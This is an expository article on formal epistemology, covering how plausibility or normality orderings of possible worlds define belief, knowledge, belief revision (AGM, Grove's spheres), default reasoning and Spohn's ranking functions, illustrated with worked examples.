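# Plausibility and normality orderings of worlds in the theory of belief and knowledge

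## Belief as truth in the most plausible worlds

A plausibility ordering ranks the ways the world might be from most to least plausible. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists use such orderings to describe what a rational person believes and how those beliefs should change. The central idea is that a person believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible possibilities their evidence leaves open. Some authors speak of normality instead of plausibility, and some also use the ordering to define knowledge.

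### Worlds, propositions and Hintikka's clause

A possible world is a complete way things might be. Huber, in *Ranking Theory*, suggests thinking of worlds as maximally specific descriptions, though one can also take them as primitive and leave their nature open. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, the proposition that it is raining in Oslo is the set of all worlds in which it is raining there. One proposition then entails another when every world in the first is also in the second, and several propositions are jointly consistent when at least one world is in all of them.

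In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka analyzed belief and knowledge in terms of possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, he held that a person believes a proposition if and only if it is true in every world compatible with what the person believes. The condition for knowledge is the same, with "knows" in place of "believes". The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* quotes a 1969 passage in which Hintikka says that any such attitude involves "a division of all possible worlds" into those that accord with it and those that do not.

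The worlds on the compatible side form the person's belief set, B. The person believes p if and only if B lies wholly inside p. Beliefs are therefore closed under logical consequence, meaning that a person believes everything their beliefs jointly entail. If B lies inside both p and q, it lies inside their overlap, so anyone who believes p and believes q also believes their conjunction. If B lies inside p and p entails q, B also lies inside q, so anyone who believes p also believes q. This would require people to believe every theorem of logic, which no actual person does. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. One common response is to read the clause as describing what a person's beliefs commit them to, whether or not they have noticed. Huber instead writes of ideal believers without the limits of people and computer programs. Nearly all the theories below accept some idealization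 of this kind.

Hintikka's clause explains belief in terms of the worlds compatible with what a person believes, so it does not explain what makes those worlds compatible. It also does not cover what happens when the person turns out to be wrong. An ordering of worlds is meant to account for both.

### Ordering the worlds

From here on, an ordering is a relation "at least as plausible as" between worlds that is reflexive (every world is at least as plausible as itself) and transitive (if u is at least as plausible as v, and v as w, then u is at least as plausible as w). One world is strictly more plausible than another when it is at least as plausible as the other but not vice versa. Two worlds are equally plausible when each is at least as plausible as the other. An ordering is total if any two worlds are comparable, meaning that one is at least as plausible as the other.

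The most plausible worlds in a set S are the members of S to which no other member is strictly preferable. With E for the set of worlds that a person's evidence leaves open, the basic definitions are:

- A person believes p if and only if p is true in all the most plausible worlds in E.
- A person believes p conditional on q if and only if p is true in all the most plausible worlds in E in which q is true.

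Ordinary belief is the special case of conditional belief in which q is trivially true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, which follows work by Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, states both clauses as theorems about orderings that meet two further conditions. The ordering must be total among the worlds that the person considers possible, and every non-empty set of worlds must have at least one most plausible member. Without the second condition, the worlds could form an endless series, each more plausible than the one before. Every proposition would then be true in all of the most plausible worlds, because there would be none, and the person would believe everything, including contradictions.

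Conditional belief is roughly what a person would believe on learning q. The two can differ when q is about the person's own beliefs. Suppose a reliable friend tells you, "Your train has left, and you don't believe it." This may well be true when your friend says it, but once you accept it, you believe that the train has left, so the second half is now false. Belief conditional on the sentence is belief about how things stood before you heard it. The two coincide for propositions that learning does not alter, such as those about where the train is.

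### A late friend

Ruth is waiting in a restaurant for Tom, who is half an hour late. She considers four worlds: one where he is stuck in traffic, one where his car has broken down, one where he has forgotten the appointment, and one where someone has kidnapped him. She finds traffic the most plausible, breakdown and forgetting less plausible but equally so, and kidnapping by far the least plausible.

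Ruth's evidence so far, that Tom is not there, leaves all four worlds open. The most plausible is the traffic world, so her belief set contains only that world. She believes that Tom is in traffic, and therefore also that he has not forgotten and that nobody has kidnapped him. Each set of worlds, including the empty set, is a proposition, so the four worlds give sixteen propositions. Ruth has an opinion on all of them, believing the eight that include the traffic world and disbelieving the other eight.

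Now suppose another guest arrives and says that the roads were clear, and that this rules out the traffic world. Of the three worlds that remain, breakdown and forgetting are tied as the most plausible, so both enter the new belief set. Ruth now believes that the car has broken down or Tom has forgotten, but she has no view as to which. She still believes that nobody has kidnapped him, although nothing she has learned rules out a kidnapping. If she next heard that Tom's car was parked outside his house in working order, she would believe that he had forgotten.

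Ruth needed the ordering when the roads turned out to be clear, because that news contradicted what she believed. If her state of mind had consisted only of her belief set, which contained just the traffic world, removing that world would have left the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every proposition, so Ruth would have ended up believing everything. With the ordering, she can instead fall back on the most plausible worlds where the roads are clear. People often picture the ordering as nested spheres of worlds, a device David Lewis had used for conditionals, with the most plausible worlds in the middle. On learning something surprising, a person moves outward to the nearest sphere that contains worlds where it is true.

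### Evidence, belief and knowledge

In the example, Ruth's evidence includes Tom's absence, and she adds the belief that he is in traffic. Goodman and Salow (2022) make the same distinction in *Epistemology Normalized* with the case of Bjorn, who steps on a cheap digital scale and sees the figure 175.4. His evidence includes the reading. His belief that his weight lies within some interval around 175.4 pounds is inductive, meaning it goes beyond what his evidence entails.

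"Evidence" here means the starting points on which a person's other beliefs build. It can include things people could be mistaken about. People misread scales, for instance, so one could take Bjorn's evidence to be only how the display looks to him and treat the reading as an inductive conclusion. This choice makes little difference to explaining how a scale tells people their weight. The distinction between evidence and inductive belief matters because the two change differently over time. Goodman and Salow's *Belief revision normalized* treats evidence as always true and only ever accumulating. Inductive beliefs can be false, and a person can gain or lose them as evidence grows, just as Ruth lost her belief about the traffic without losing any evidence.

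Inductive belief also differs from knowledge. What a person knows is true, so the actual world is always among the worlds compatible with their knowledge, but it need not be in their belief set. If someone has kidnapped Tom, Ruth's belief that he is in traffic is reasonable but false.

Defining knowledge as reasonable belief that happens to be true does not solve this problem, as the four worlds show. Suppose again that the kidnapping is real. On this definition, Ruth knows exactly what is true in both the traffic world, which is the only one in her belief set, and the kidnapping world, which is the actual one. In both worlds, the car has not broken down and Tom has not forgotten the appointment. So Ruth would know that Tom has not forgotten, even though she is sitting in the restaurant with no idea what has happened. This is a version of the problem that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963 for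 the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and Goodman and Salow make the same point with Bjorn and his scale. A definition of knowledge has to keep more worlds open than these two, and the ordering is a natural way to select them.

Belief and knowledge are still connected. The belief at issue in much of this literature is weaker than absolute certainty but stronger than the everyday attitude of someone who "believes" that a certain horse will win a race. Goodman and Salow hold that one should not dismiss a possibility if, given one's evidence, one has no hope of knowing that it is not the case. When things are as normal as one's evidence allows, belief and knowledge coincide, so if Tom is in traffic after all, Ruth knows it. Some readers will think this credits Ruth with knowledge too easily. Their objection bears on how much more plausible one world must be than another before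 a person may disregard the less plausible one.

### Why high probability is not enough

Belief can also be tied directly to probability. According to the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, people should believe a proposition if and only if its probability, given their evidence, is at least as high as some threshold. The thesis is simple and explains why more evidence can lead a person to form a belief, but it faces the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg posed in 1961.

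In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If the threshold is 0.99, the thesis implies that you believe of each ticket that it will lose. You also believe that one of the tickets will win, since that has probability 1. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

The beliefs are not closed under logical consequence either. The probability that the first ten tickets all lose is 0.990, which just reaches the threshold, but for the first eleven it is 0.989, which falls short. You would believe of each of the eleven tickets that it will lose, but not that all eleven will. The example illustrates a general theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* calls "Conjunction Costs Probability": a conjunction is less probable than either of its parts, unless that part has no chance of being true without the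 other.

For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery brings the paradox back. At 0.9999, 10,000 tickets are enough. A threshold of exactly 1 would avoid the paradox but rule out nearly all inductive belief. Goodman and Salow describe a bag that holds either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, as often as they like. If the bag holds six red balls, enough draws should let them conclude that it does, yet no number of draws brings the probability to 1. If these draws can't support a belief, it is hard to see how scientific evidence ever could.

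Defining belief as truth in the most plausible worlds avoids the paradox because it guarantees that all of a person's beliefs can be true together. Each belief is true in every world in the belief set, and that set is never empty. Closure follows as it did for Hintikka. In the lottery there are 1,000 relevant worlds, one for each possible winner, and it is natural to rank them as equally plausible, so they all belong to the belief set. You therefore believe that some ticket will win, but you don't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose.

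This means that someone can fail to believe a proposition with probability 0.999 while believing a less probable one. Suppose that Ruth's evidence, before she hears about the roads, gives traffic a probability of 40%, breakdown and forgetting 29.5% each, and kidnapping 1%. She believes that nobody has kidnapped Tom, which is 99% probable, but does not believe that her lottery ticket will lose, which is 99.9% probable. No probability threshold for belief could include the first proposition and exclude the second.

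Defenders of the Lockean thesis can fairly reply that closure creates problems too. Consider a historian whose book makes 100 independent claims, each 99% probable. If the historian believes every claim, closure requires believing that the book contains no errors, which is only about 37% probable. Most authors would rather admit in the preface that the book surely contains some mistake. Philosophers call this difficulty for closure the preface paradox. A plausibility ordering guarantees that beliefs are consistent and closed, even when they are jointly improbable.

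### What the ordering measures, and how it yields belief

The definitions so far do not specify what makes one world more plausible than another. Anyone who builds a theory on them must therefore explain what the ordering measures and how it yields belief or knowledge.

The ordering might represent a person's dispositions, that is, what they would fall back on if their present beliefs proved wrong. Ruth's ordering would then be a fact about Ruth, and someone who found kidnapping more plausible than traffic would have a different ordering but not necessarily a worse one. Or it might represent something the person can get wrong, such as how much a situation departs from the normal course of things, or how probable it is. Calling it an ordering of "normality" or "plausibility" does not settle which of these it measures. Goodman and Salow use "normality" in deference to earlier authors, remark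 that "plausibility" would arguably have been the more natural term, and ask readers to understand the relation through its role in their theory of belief and knowledge.

The simplest rule for deriving belief from the ordering counts only the most plausible worlds. Goodman and Salow instead let a person disregard a world only if it is *sufficiently* less normal than some other world the person's evidence leaves open. On that rule, if traffic is more plausible than breakdown or forgetting, but not by enough, Ruth's initial belief set contains all three worlds, and she believes only that nobody has kidnapped Tom.

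The choice of rule for belief depends on what the ordering measures. If the ordering ranks single worlds by their probability, the simplest rule has Ruth believe that Tom is in traffic, even though this is only 40% likely. A theorist who wants probability to fix the ordering therefore has good reason to require a sufficient difference. One who thinks the ordering measures something else may still accept the simplest rule, but must say what the ordering measures.

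## From Lewis's similarity spheres to belief revision

Nested spheres come from work on counterfactuals, conditionals about what would be the case if things were different. There, the ordering ranks worlds by how similar they are to the actual world. Theorists of belief kept the structure but changed what lies at its centre.

### Lewis's spheres

David Lewis presented his theory in the book *Counterfactuals* (1973), five years after Robert Stalnaker proposed a similar one. In *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, Lewis (1981) discusses a version of the sentence "If I looked in my pocket for a penny, I would find one". If there is a penny in the speaker's pocket, worlds where the speaker looks and the pocket is empty differ from the actual world more than they need to, so we can ignore them, and the sentence is true. If the pocket is empty, the sentence is false.

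Lewis surrounds the actual world with nested sets of worlds called spheres. Each sphere contains all the worlds that resemble the actual world to at least a certain degree. The innermost sphere contains only the actual world, because no other world is as similar to the actual world as it is to itself. Lewis calls this condition centering.

Call a world where A is true an A-world. On Lewis's account, "If A were true, C would be true" holds if and only if one of these conditions is met:

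- No sphere contains any A-worlds.
- Some sphere contains at least one A-world, and C is true in every A-world in that sphere.

If there are finitely many worlds, this means that C is true in all the A-worlds closest to the actual world. If there are infinitely many, there may be no closest A-worlds, only an endless series of closer and closer ones. When A is actually true, the innermost sphere contains an A-world, so the conditional is true exactly when C is.

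Adding to the antecedent can make a true counterfactual false. The speaker with a penny in their pocket would find one if they looked, but not if they had spent all their money this morning and then looked. Worlds where they have spent the money are further from the actual world, and in those worlds the pocket is empty.

Spheres and orderings can each be defined from the other. World u is at least as close as world v if every sphere containing v also contains u. Conversely, for any world v, the worlds at least as close as v form a sphere. The ordering is total because the spheres are nested. If u and v were incomparable, one sphere would contain u but not v and another would contain v but not u, so neither sphere could lie inside the other.

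The assumption that any two worlds are comparable may seem unrealistic. The philosopher John Pollock used a single partial ordering, which allows worlds to differ from the actual one in incomparable ways. Lewis accepts that ordinary usage does not settle every comparison, but he concludes that usage is compatible with several total orderings, which disagree on the unsettled comparisons. If there are finitely many worlds, both accounts make the same counterfactuals determinately true.

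### A different centre

Because beliefs can be false, spheres that represent them cannot always have the actual world at their centre. The innermost sphere is instead the belief set, B, which may contain many worlds. If someone really has kidnapped Tom, the actual world is in the outermost of Ruth's spheres.

The two kinds of sphere can give different answers even when a person's beliefs are true. Suppose that Tom is stuck in traffic, as Ruth believes. If he were not, he would plausibly be at the restaurant by now, since in the most similar worlds with clear roads he sets off at the same time and arrives. But if Ruth learned that he was not in traffic, she would conclude that his car had broken down or that he had forgotten, because she can see that he isn't at the restaurant. The worlds in her case therefore cannot be ordered by similarity to the actual world.

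### The AGM postulates

The best-known theory of belief revision began with sentences rather than worlds. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson studied how to remove a sentence from a body of beliefs and how to add one. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on the link between belief change and conditionals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their model, called AGM after their initials, and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the field.

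In Huber's example of the problem, Sophia expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and believes that weather forecasts are never wrong. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She can no longer keep both her belief about Wednesday and her trust in forecasts, and logic alone does not determine which she should give up.

She cannot learn this from AGM either. It gives general conditions, or postulates, that any reasonable way of revising beliefs should meet. The original postulates are about sets of sentences, but they are easier to compare with spheres when translated into sets of worlds. In the table, B∗A is the belief set after revising by A, and ∩ means the overlap of two sets.

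| Postulate | In words | In terms of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Success | After learning A, the person believes A. | B∗A lies inside A. |
| Consistency | If A is consistent, so are the new beliefs. | If A is non-empty, so is B∗A. |
| Inclusion | The new beliefs all follow from the old ones together with A. | B∩A lies inside B∗A. |
| Preservation | If A is compatible with the old beliefs, the person keeps them all. | If B∩A is non-empty, B∗A lies inside B. |
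| Conjunction (two postulates) | Learning "A and C" has the same effect as learning A and then adding C, provided C is compatible with the beliefs held after learning A. | If (B∗A)∩C is non-empty, B∗(A∩C) = (B∗A)∩C. |

The other two of the usual eight postulates are congruence, which makes the result depend on the content of the information rather than its wording, and closure under logical consequence. Both hold automatically when beliefs and information are sets of worlds.

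Success is a strong idealization, since people often reject a surprising report instead of believing it. The postulate is more reasonable if A is something the person has already decided to accept.

Together, success, inclusion and preservation require that when new information is compatible with one's beliefs, one keeps the worlds in B where the information is true and drops the rest. Preservation forbids losing beliefs in this case. Once Ruth believed that Tom's car had broken down or he had forgotten, the news that his car was working was compatible with her beliefs, so preservation required her to go on believing that nobody had kidnapped him. This seems right in Ruth's case, although philosophers have offered counterexamples to the general principle.

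When the information contradicts what a person believes, the postulates allow many different revisions. They describe a class of revision functions without giving a way to construct one, as Peppas and Williams (1995) point out in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*. One construction ranks beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant the person is to give them up. If Sophia's trust in forecasts is more entrenched than her belief about Wednesday, she gives up the belief about Wednesday. The other main construction uses spheres.

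### Grove's theorem

Grove (1988) models belief revision with nested spheres of worlds in *Two modellings for theory change*. The innermost sphere is B, and the outermost is the set of all worlds. For every consistent sentence A, there must be a smallest sphere containing at least one A-world. When B is revised by A, the A-worlds in that sphere become the new belief set. Grove proved that a way of revising B satisfies the AGM postulates if and only if some system of spheres around B generates it in this way.

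Revision by spheres satisfies the postulates. The new belief set contains only A-worlds, which gives success, and at least one of them, which gives consistency. If A is compatible with B, the smallest sphere containing A-worlds is B itself, so the new belief set is B∩A, as inclusion and preservation require. For the conjunction postulates, let S be the smallest sphere containing A-worlds, and suppose that C is true in some of the A-worlds in S. No smaller sphere contains any A-worlds, so S is also the smallest sphere containing worlds where both A and C are true. Revising by "A and C" therefore selects exactly those worlds from the revision by A in which C is true.

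The other direction recovers an ordering from a person's revisions, given that they satisfy the postulates. Suppose there are finitely many worlds and B is not empty. World u counts as at least as plausible as world v if u is in the belief set the person would have after learning only that one of the two is actual. By success and consistency, that set contains u, v or both, so any two worlds are comparable.

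The conjunction postulates make the ordering transitive. Suppose u is at least as plausible as v, v is at least as plausible as w, and the person learns that one of the three worlds is actual. If the new belief set contains w, it must also contain v. Otherwise, learning next that the actual world is v or w would leave only w, which contradicts the assumption that v is at least as plausible as w. Likewise, if the set contains v, it must contain u. It contains at least one of the three worlds, so it contains u. Narrowing the options to u and w then leaves u in the belief set, which means that u is at least as plausible as w. A similar argument shows that revising by any proposition A selects exactly the most plausible A-worlds. Economists infer a shopper's preferences from choices between goods in much the same way.

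With infinitely many worlds, the proof needs more care because sentences cannot always single out a given set of worlds. For example, in a language with infinitely many independent basic sentences, if a set contains every world except one, the only sentences true throughout it are logical truths, which are also true in the missing world. Priest and Tanaka (1997) showed in *On an Error in Grove's Proof* that Grove's argument for the conjunction postulates had overlooked this possibility. They gave two repairs, one of which Grove had pointed out in correspondence, so the theorem stands.

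Anyone who accepts the AGM postulates is therefore committed to revising their beliefs as if they were using a total plausibility ordering of possible worlds, even if they have never thought about such worlds. The theorem does not determine what this ordering measures or which ordering a person should have.

### What normally holds

Researchers in artificial intelligence arrived at similar structures by studying defaults, which are generalizations that allow exceptions, the standard example being "birds fly." People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, because adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

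Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, read "if A, normally C" as true when C holds in all the most normal A-worlds. The actual world has no special place in this definition, so a single flightless bird does not refute "if something is a bird, it normally flies". An actual case of A without C does, however, refute the counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true".

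Their preferential models allow some worlds to be incomparable. The models order "states" rather than worlds, so the same world can appear at more than one place in the ordering. They proved that these models capture exactly a small set of rules called system P. One of its rules, cautious monotonicity, lets people add what they already expected to their premises without losing conclusions. If you expect rain tonight and also expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow's race, you should expect Fireball to win if it does rain tonight. Another rule allows reasoning by cases. If the party will normally be great if John comes, and also if Cathy comes, it will normally be great if at least one of them comes. Kraus and colleagues mainly want to study these rules and treat the ordering as a technical tool for doing so, so they do not need to say what normality is.

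The penguin example involves three defaults: penguins are normally birds, penguins normally don't fly, and birds normally fly. The following ordering of worlds makes all three true.

| Level | What Tweety is like |
|---|---|
| Most normal | A flying bird that is not a penguin, or neither a bird nor a penguin |
| Less normal | A flightless bird, whether or not it is a penguin |
| Least normal | A penguin that flies or is not a bird |

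The most normal worlds where Tweety is a bird are at the top level, and Tweety flies in all of them. There are no penguins at that level, so someone who learns that Tweety is a penguin has to move down to the next level, where penguins are flightless birds. The more specific default therefore overrides the more general one without a separate priority rule.

In any ordering that satisfies the three defaults, birds are also normally not penguins. Suppose that Tweety were a penguin in one of the most normal bird-worlds. Tweety would fly there, because birds normally fly. But penguins normally don't fly, so there would be a more normal penguin-world in which Tweety was flightless. Since penguins are normally birds, Tweety would be a bird in that world too, which contradicts the assumption that the original world was among the most normal bird-worlds.

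System P does not guarantee rational monotonicity, the counterpart of preservation. Rational monotonicity requires that if C normally holds when A does, and A does not normally rule out B, then C normally holds when both A and B do. Under this rule, if you expect the party to be great, but would not expect this if Peter came, you should expect Peter not to come.

The rule can fail when some worlds are incomparable. *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor 1992) shows this with a small model credited to Makinson, which fits a variant of Ruth's case. Suppose she considers only traffic, forgetting and kidnapping, and finds traffic more plausible than kidnapping but cannot compare forgetting with either. No world is more plausible than the traffic world or the forgetting world, so she believes that Tom is in traffic or has forgotten, and hence that nobody has kidnapped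 him. She then learns that he is not in traffic. This is compatible with her beliefs, but it removes the only world that was more plausible than kidnapping, so she now has no view on whether someone has kidnapped him.

Lehmann and Magidor proved that adding rational monotonicity to system P yields exactly the patterns of reasoning that ranked models generate. In a ranked model, the worlds fall into levels, as in the penguin table, so any two are comparable. Lewis's way of reconciling gaps with total orderings does not preserve rational monotonicity. If Ruth believes only what holds on every total ordering that puts traffic ahead of kidnapping, she still loses her belief, because some of those orderings also put kidnapping ahead of forgetting.

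Lehmann and Magidor support rational monotonicity by observing that people who follow it need not withdraw conclusions when they learn something they had no reason to expect to be false. That makes revision simpler, but it does not show that someone in Ruth's position would be unreasonable to change her mind.

Requiring a ranked model doesn't determine which conclusions to draw from a list of defaults. The three defaults about birds leave open whether green birds fly, and some ranked models that satisfy them make green birds flightless. Lehmann and Magidor's solution, called rational closure, in effect treats every world as being as normal as the defaults allow. It follows that green birds normally fly and black penguins normally don't. The method can be too cautious. If Swedes are normally tall and blond, it supports no conclusion about a short Swede's hair, because short Swedes are already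 exceptional. Lehmann and Magidor defend this caution by arguing that it is easier to add a missing default later than to remove an unwanted conclusion. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes rational closure as the basic form of default inference but not the only acceptable one.

### After the first revision

Grove's construction takes a person's system of spheres and a piece of information and returns a new belief set, but not the new system of spheres the person will need the next time something contradicts their beliefs.

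If Ruth starts again with her four original worlds and accepts the guest's report that the roads are clear, though she might later have to give it up, her new belief set contains the breakdown and forgetting worlds. She could now rank traffic next and kidnapping last, as before, or put traffic last, behind every world that fits the report. Her beliefs are the same under both orderings for now. But if she then learns that the car is fine and Tom has not forgotten, she will conclude under the first ordering that the guest was wrong and Tom is in traffic, and under the second that someone has kidnapped him.

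The AGM postulates permit both. They determine the result of a second revision only when the new information is compatible with the result of the first, in which case Ruth drops the worlds that the new information rules out. Which ordering she should adopt seems to depend on how firmly she accepts the guest's report, and an ordering of worlds alone does not represent this. According to Huber, Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking functions, which assign numbers to worlds, to solve the problem of repeated revision.

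## Spohn's ranking functions

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn writes in *Ranks AGM Style* that belief revision theory "does not deserve its name" until it solves the problem of repeated revision, because until then it does not fully describe how beliefs change. His solution is to replace the ordering with numbers.

### Two rules that use only the ordering

*Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988), in which Spohn presents this solution, starts by trying to do without numbers. It examines two rules for reordering the worlds after someone learns A. Belief revision theorists now know them by these names:

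- *Lexicographic revision* puts every A-world ahead of every other world, and otherwise keeps the old order.
- *Natural revision* moves only the most plausible A-worlds to the front and leaves all other worlds in their old order.

Lexicographic and natural revision produce the two orderings that Ruth could adopt after the guest's report. Under lexicographic revision, she must sooner believe that there was a kidnapping than that a stranger was mistaken about the roads, and Spohn objects that only the most certain information could justify this. He finds natural revision too timid, because a person gives up the new information as soon as something that follows from it and their other beliefs turns out to be false.

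Both rules also make the order in which reports arrive matter where it should not. Suppose Ruth has no view on whether a restaurant serves fish or whether it takes cards. One waiter says it serves fish, another then says it takes cards, and Ruth believes them both. Later she learns that exactly one of them was right. Under lexicographic revision she believes the waiter who spoke last, and under natural revision she believes the one who spoke first. Order may matter when reports conflict, but these are compatible and unrelated.

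A person also cannot always undo the change. Suppose one person ranks traffic first, then forgetting, then kidnapping, while another also ranks traffic first but puts kidnapping ahead of forgetting. If both learn that Tom has not forgotten, lexicographic revision leaves them with the same ordering of traffic, kidnapping, forgetting. Because they now share an ordering, no further rule applied to it could return both to their original states.

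Spohn found little earlier work on the problem. William Harper had stated its probabilistic counterpart in 1976. Gärdenfors had described series of revisions by holding fixed how important each proposition is to the person. Spohn objected that this importance is part of the person's state of mind and should be able to change too. He concluded that a rule for revision must take into account how firmly the person accepts the new information, and that the distances between worlds matter as well as their order.

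### Ranks and the update rule

A ranking function, written κ, assigns each world a whole number called its rank, and gives at least one world rank 0. (Spohn's original definition also allows infinite ordinal numbers.) The rank measures how strongly the person disbelieves that the world is actual. A non-empty proposition has the rank of its least disbelieved worlds:

κ(A) = the lowest κ(w) among the worlds w in A.

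The empty proposition has infinite rank. A person disbelieves A if κ(A) is above 0, and believes A if κ(not-A) is above 0. The belief set therefore consists of the worlds with rank 0. A rank of 0 for A means only that the person does not disbelieve it. If A and not-A both have rank 0, the person has no view on A. The higher the rank of not-A, the more firmly the person believes A.

The conditional rank of B given A is a difference:

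κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

It measures how much further the person must go to reach worlds where B is also true, starting from the least disbelieved A-worlds. Evidence can now arrive with a stated firmness n, which is the rank that not-A should have afterwards. If A and not-A both have finite ranks, the new rank of each world w is:

- κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true in w;
- κ(w) − κ(not-A) + n, if A is false in w.

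The ranks of the A-worlds all shift by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. The ranks of the other worlds also shift by a common amount, so that the lowest becomes n. Differences in rank within each group stay the same, because information about A alone gives no reason to change them.

### The same ordering, opposite beliefs

Suppose Ruth's friend Naomi is also waiting for Tom, and ignore the possibility that his car has broken down. Both women find traffic most plausible, then forgetting, then kidnapping, but Naomi finds kidnapping much less plausible than Ruth does. A colleague of Tom's phones to say that Tom has remembered the dinner. This is evidence for the proposition containing the traffic and kidnapping worlds, and both women accept it with firmness 3.

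| World | Ruth before | Ruth after | Naomi before | Naomi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgetting | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Kidnapping | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The traffic and kidnapping worlds keep their ranks, because the more plausible of the two already has rank 0. The forgetting world moves from rank 1 to rank 3. Both women still believe that Tom is in traffic.

Then they learn that the roads are clear, which rules out the traffic world. In Ruth's column, kidnapping has the lowest remaining rank, so she believes that someone has kidnapped Tom. In Naomi's column, forgetting has the lowest remaining rank, so she believes that Tom has forgotten and the colleague was wrong. The two women started with the same ordering and accepted the same evidence with the same firmness, so a rule that uses only the ordering and the evidence must give them the same beliefs. Lexicographic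 revision would lead both to believe that Tom was kidnapped, and natural revision would lead both to believe that he forgot.

The rule also handles Sophia's weather forecast example. In *Belief Revision II*, Huber (2014) gives her trust in forecasts an initial firmness of 7, her belief in rain on Tuesday 5, and her belief in sunshine on Wednesday 1. As before, she gives up her belief about Wednesday when she hears the forecast. Tuesday then turns out sunny. With Huber's ranks, she concludes that forecasts can be wrong, not that she misheard this one, and she expects sunshine on Wednesday again.

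The order of the waiters' reports no longer matters either. If Ruth accepts that the restaurant serves fish with firmness 2 and that it takes cards with firmness 4, then "fish but no cards" gets rank 4 and "cards but no fish" gets rank 2, whichever report came first. If she then learns that only one waiter was right, she believes the one she trusted more. Spohn proves that two updates commute when the person initially disbelieves none of the three combinations in which at least one report is true.

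The same rule covers losing a belief. Updating with firmness 0 leaves the person with no view on A, and updating with a positive firmness below the present one weakens the belief without removing it. A person can also undo an update by applying the rule again with the old values. This would be impossible after an update with infinite firmness, since no later evidence could lower the rank of not-A, so Spohn gives every non-empty proposition a finite rank.

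Firmness measures how strongly a proposition is believed after the update, not the weight of the evidence. If a second colleague phoned with the same news and Ruth again applied the rule with firmness 3, her ranks would stay the same, even if the two colleagues had never spoken to each other. In a variant that Shenoy proposed in 1991, the number is instead the size of the shift, so a second independent report makes forgetting even less plausible. Huber points out that each rule can be defined in terms of the other.

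Ranks also allow a stricter standard for belief. Suppose a person believes A only if not-A has a rank of at least 2. Their beliefs remain consistent and closed under logical consequence, but preservation can fail, as Raidl and Rott observe in *Threshold-based belief change*. With her original ranks of 0, 1 and 2, Ruth would believe that nobody has kidnapped Tom but have no view on whether he is in traffic or has forgotten. If she then learned that he was not in traffic, the rank of forgetting would fall to 0 and that of kidnapping to 1. She would no longer believe that nobody has kidnapped him, although the news was compatible with everything she believed. Unlike the earlier failure of preservation, this one occurs even though Ruth can compare all the worlds.

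### Ranks and probabilities

Ranking functions obey laws much like those of probability, with the minimum in place of the sum and the difference in place of the quotient.

| | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A logical truth | 1 | 0 |
| A contradiction | 0 | ∞ |
| A or B | P(A) + P(B), if they exclude each other | The lower of κ(A) and κ(B) |
| B given A | P(A and B) ÷ P(A) | κ(A and B) − κ(A) |
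| A and B, if independent | P(A) × P(B) | κ(A) + κ(B) |

Spohn explains the resemblance between ranks and probabilities with infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If ε is an infinitesimal, rank n can be read as a probability of roughly εⁿ. Adding ε and ε³ gives roughly ε, since ε³ is negligible beside it, so the sum has the lower of the two ranks. Multiplying them gives ε⁴, so the product's rank is the sum of the two ranks.

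This also distinguishes ranks from ordinary small probabilities, since a thousand possibilities of rank 1 together still have rank 1, while a thousand chances of one in a thousand can add up to certainty. In a fair lottery, at least one ticket's winning must therefore have rank 0. Since the tickets are alike, each ticket's winning has rank 0, which avoids the lottery paradox as before.

The British economist George Shackle had come close to ranks with his "degrees of potential surprise". These run from 0 to 1, and a disjunction is as surprising as its less surprising part. Spohn calls the similarity to his own theory "amazing", but finds no workable account of conditional surprise in Shackle. Shackle takes the surprise of "A and B" to be the larger of the surprise of A and the surprise of B given A. Two independent and equally surprising events would then be no more surprising together than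 either is alone. Spohn instead adds the two values, which gives meaning to the distances between ranks.

Ranks also allow a definition of independence. Two propositions are independent if the rank of each combination of them and their negations is the sum of the separate ranks. Evidence about one then leaves the rank of the other unchanged. A plain ordering offers no good substitute. One could call B irrelevant to A if learning B or its negation never changes whether the person believes A, disbelieves it or has no view. But preservation would then make everything a person has no view on irrelevant to everything they believe. Huber gives the example of a fan who believes that a team will win, and still believes it after hearing that the captain is unfit. The news is relevant because it makes the belief less firm. Ranks can represent this change, since the team's losing might have rank 3 if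 the captain is fit and rank 1 if not.

When evidence changes only how firmly a person believes B, anything that was independent of B stays independent of it. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has argued that this is a problem for both ranking theory and probability theory. Before you look at a scarf, the colour of the lamp above it has no bearing on the colour of the scarf. You then look and come to believe that the scarf is red. If you later discover that the lamp gives red light, you should become less sure, but if the two colours are still independent, the discovery makes no difference. A defender can reply that the rule applies only if the experience directly affects nothing more specific than whether the scarf is red, and that looking at the scarf also affects something more specific, such as whether it is red and in normal light. This reply saves the rule, but the person must then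 work out which propositions an experience directly affects.

### What orderings can settle without numbers

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl (1997) also set out to constrain repeated revision, but without ranks. Huber restates their four postulates as conditions on how the ordering may change when someone learns A:

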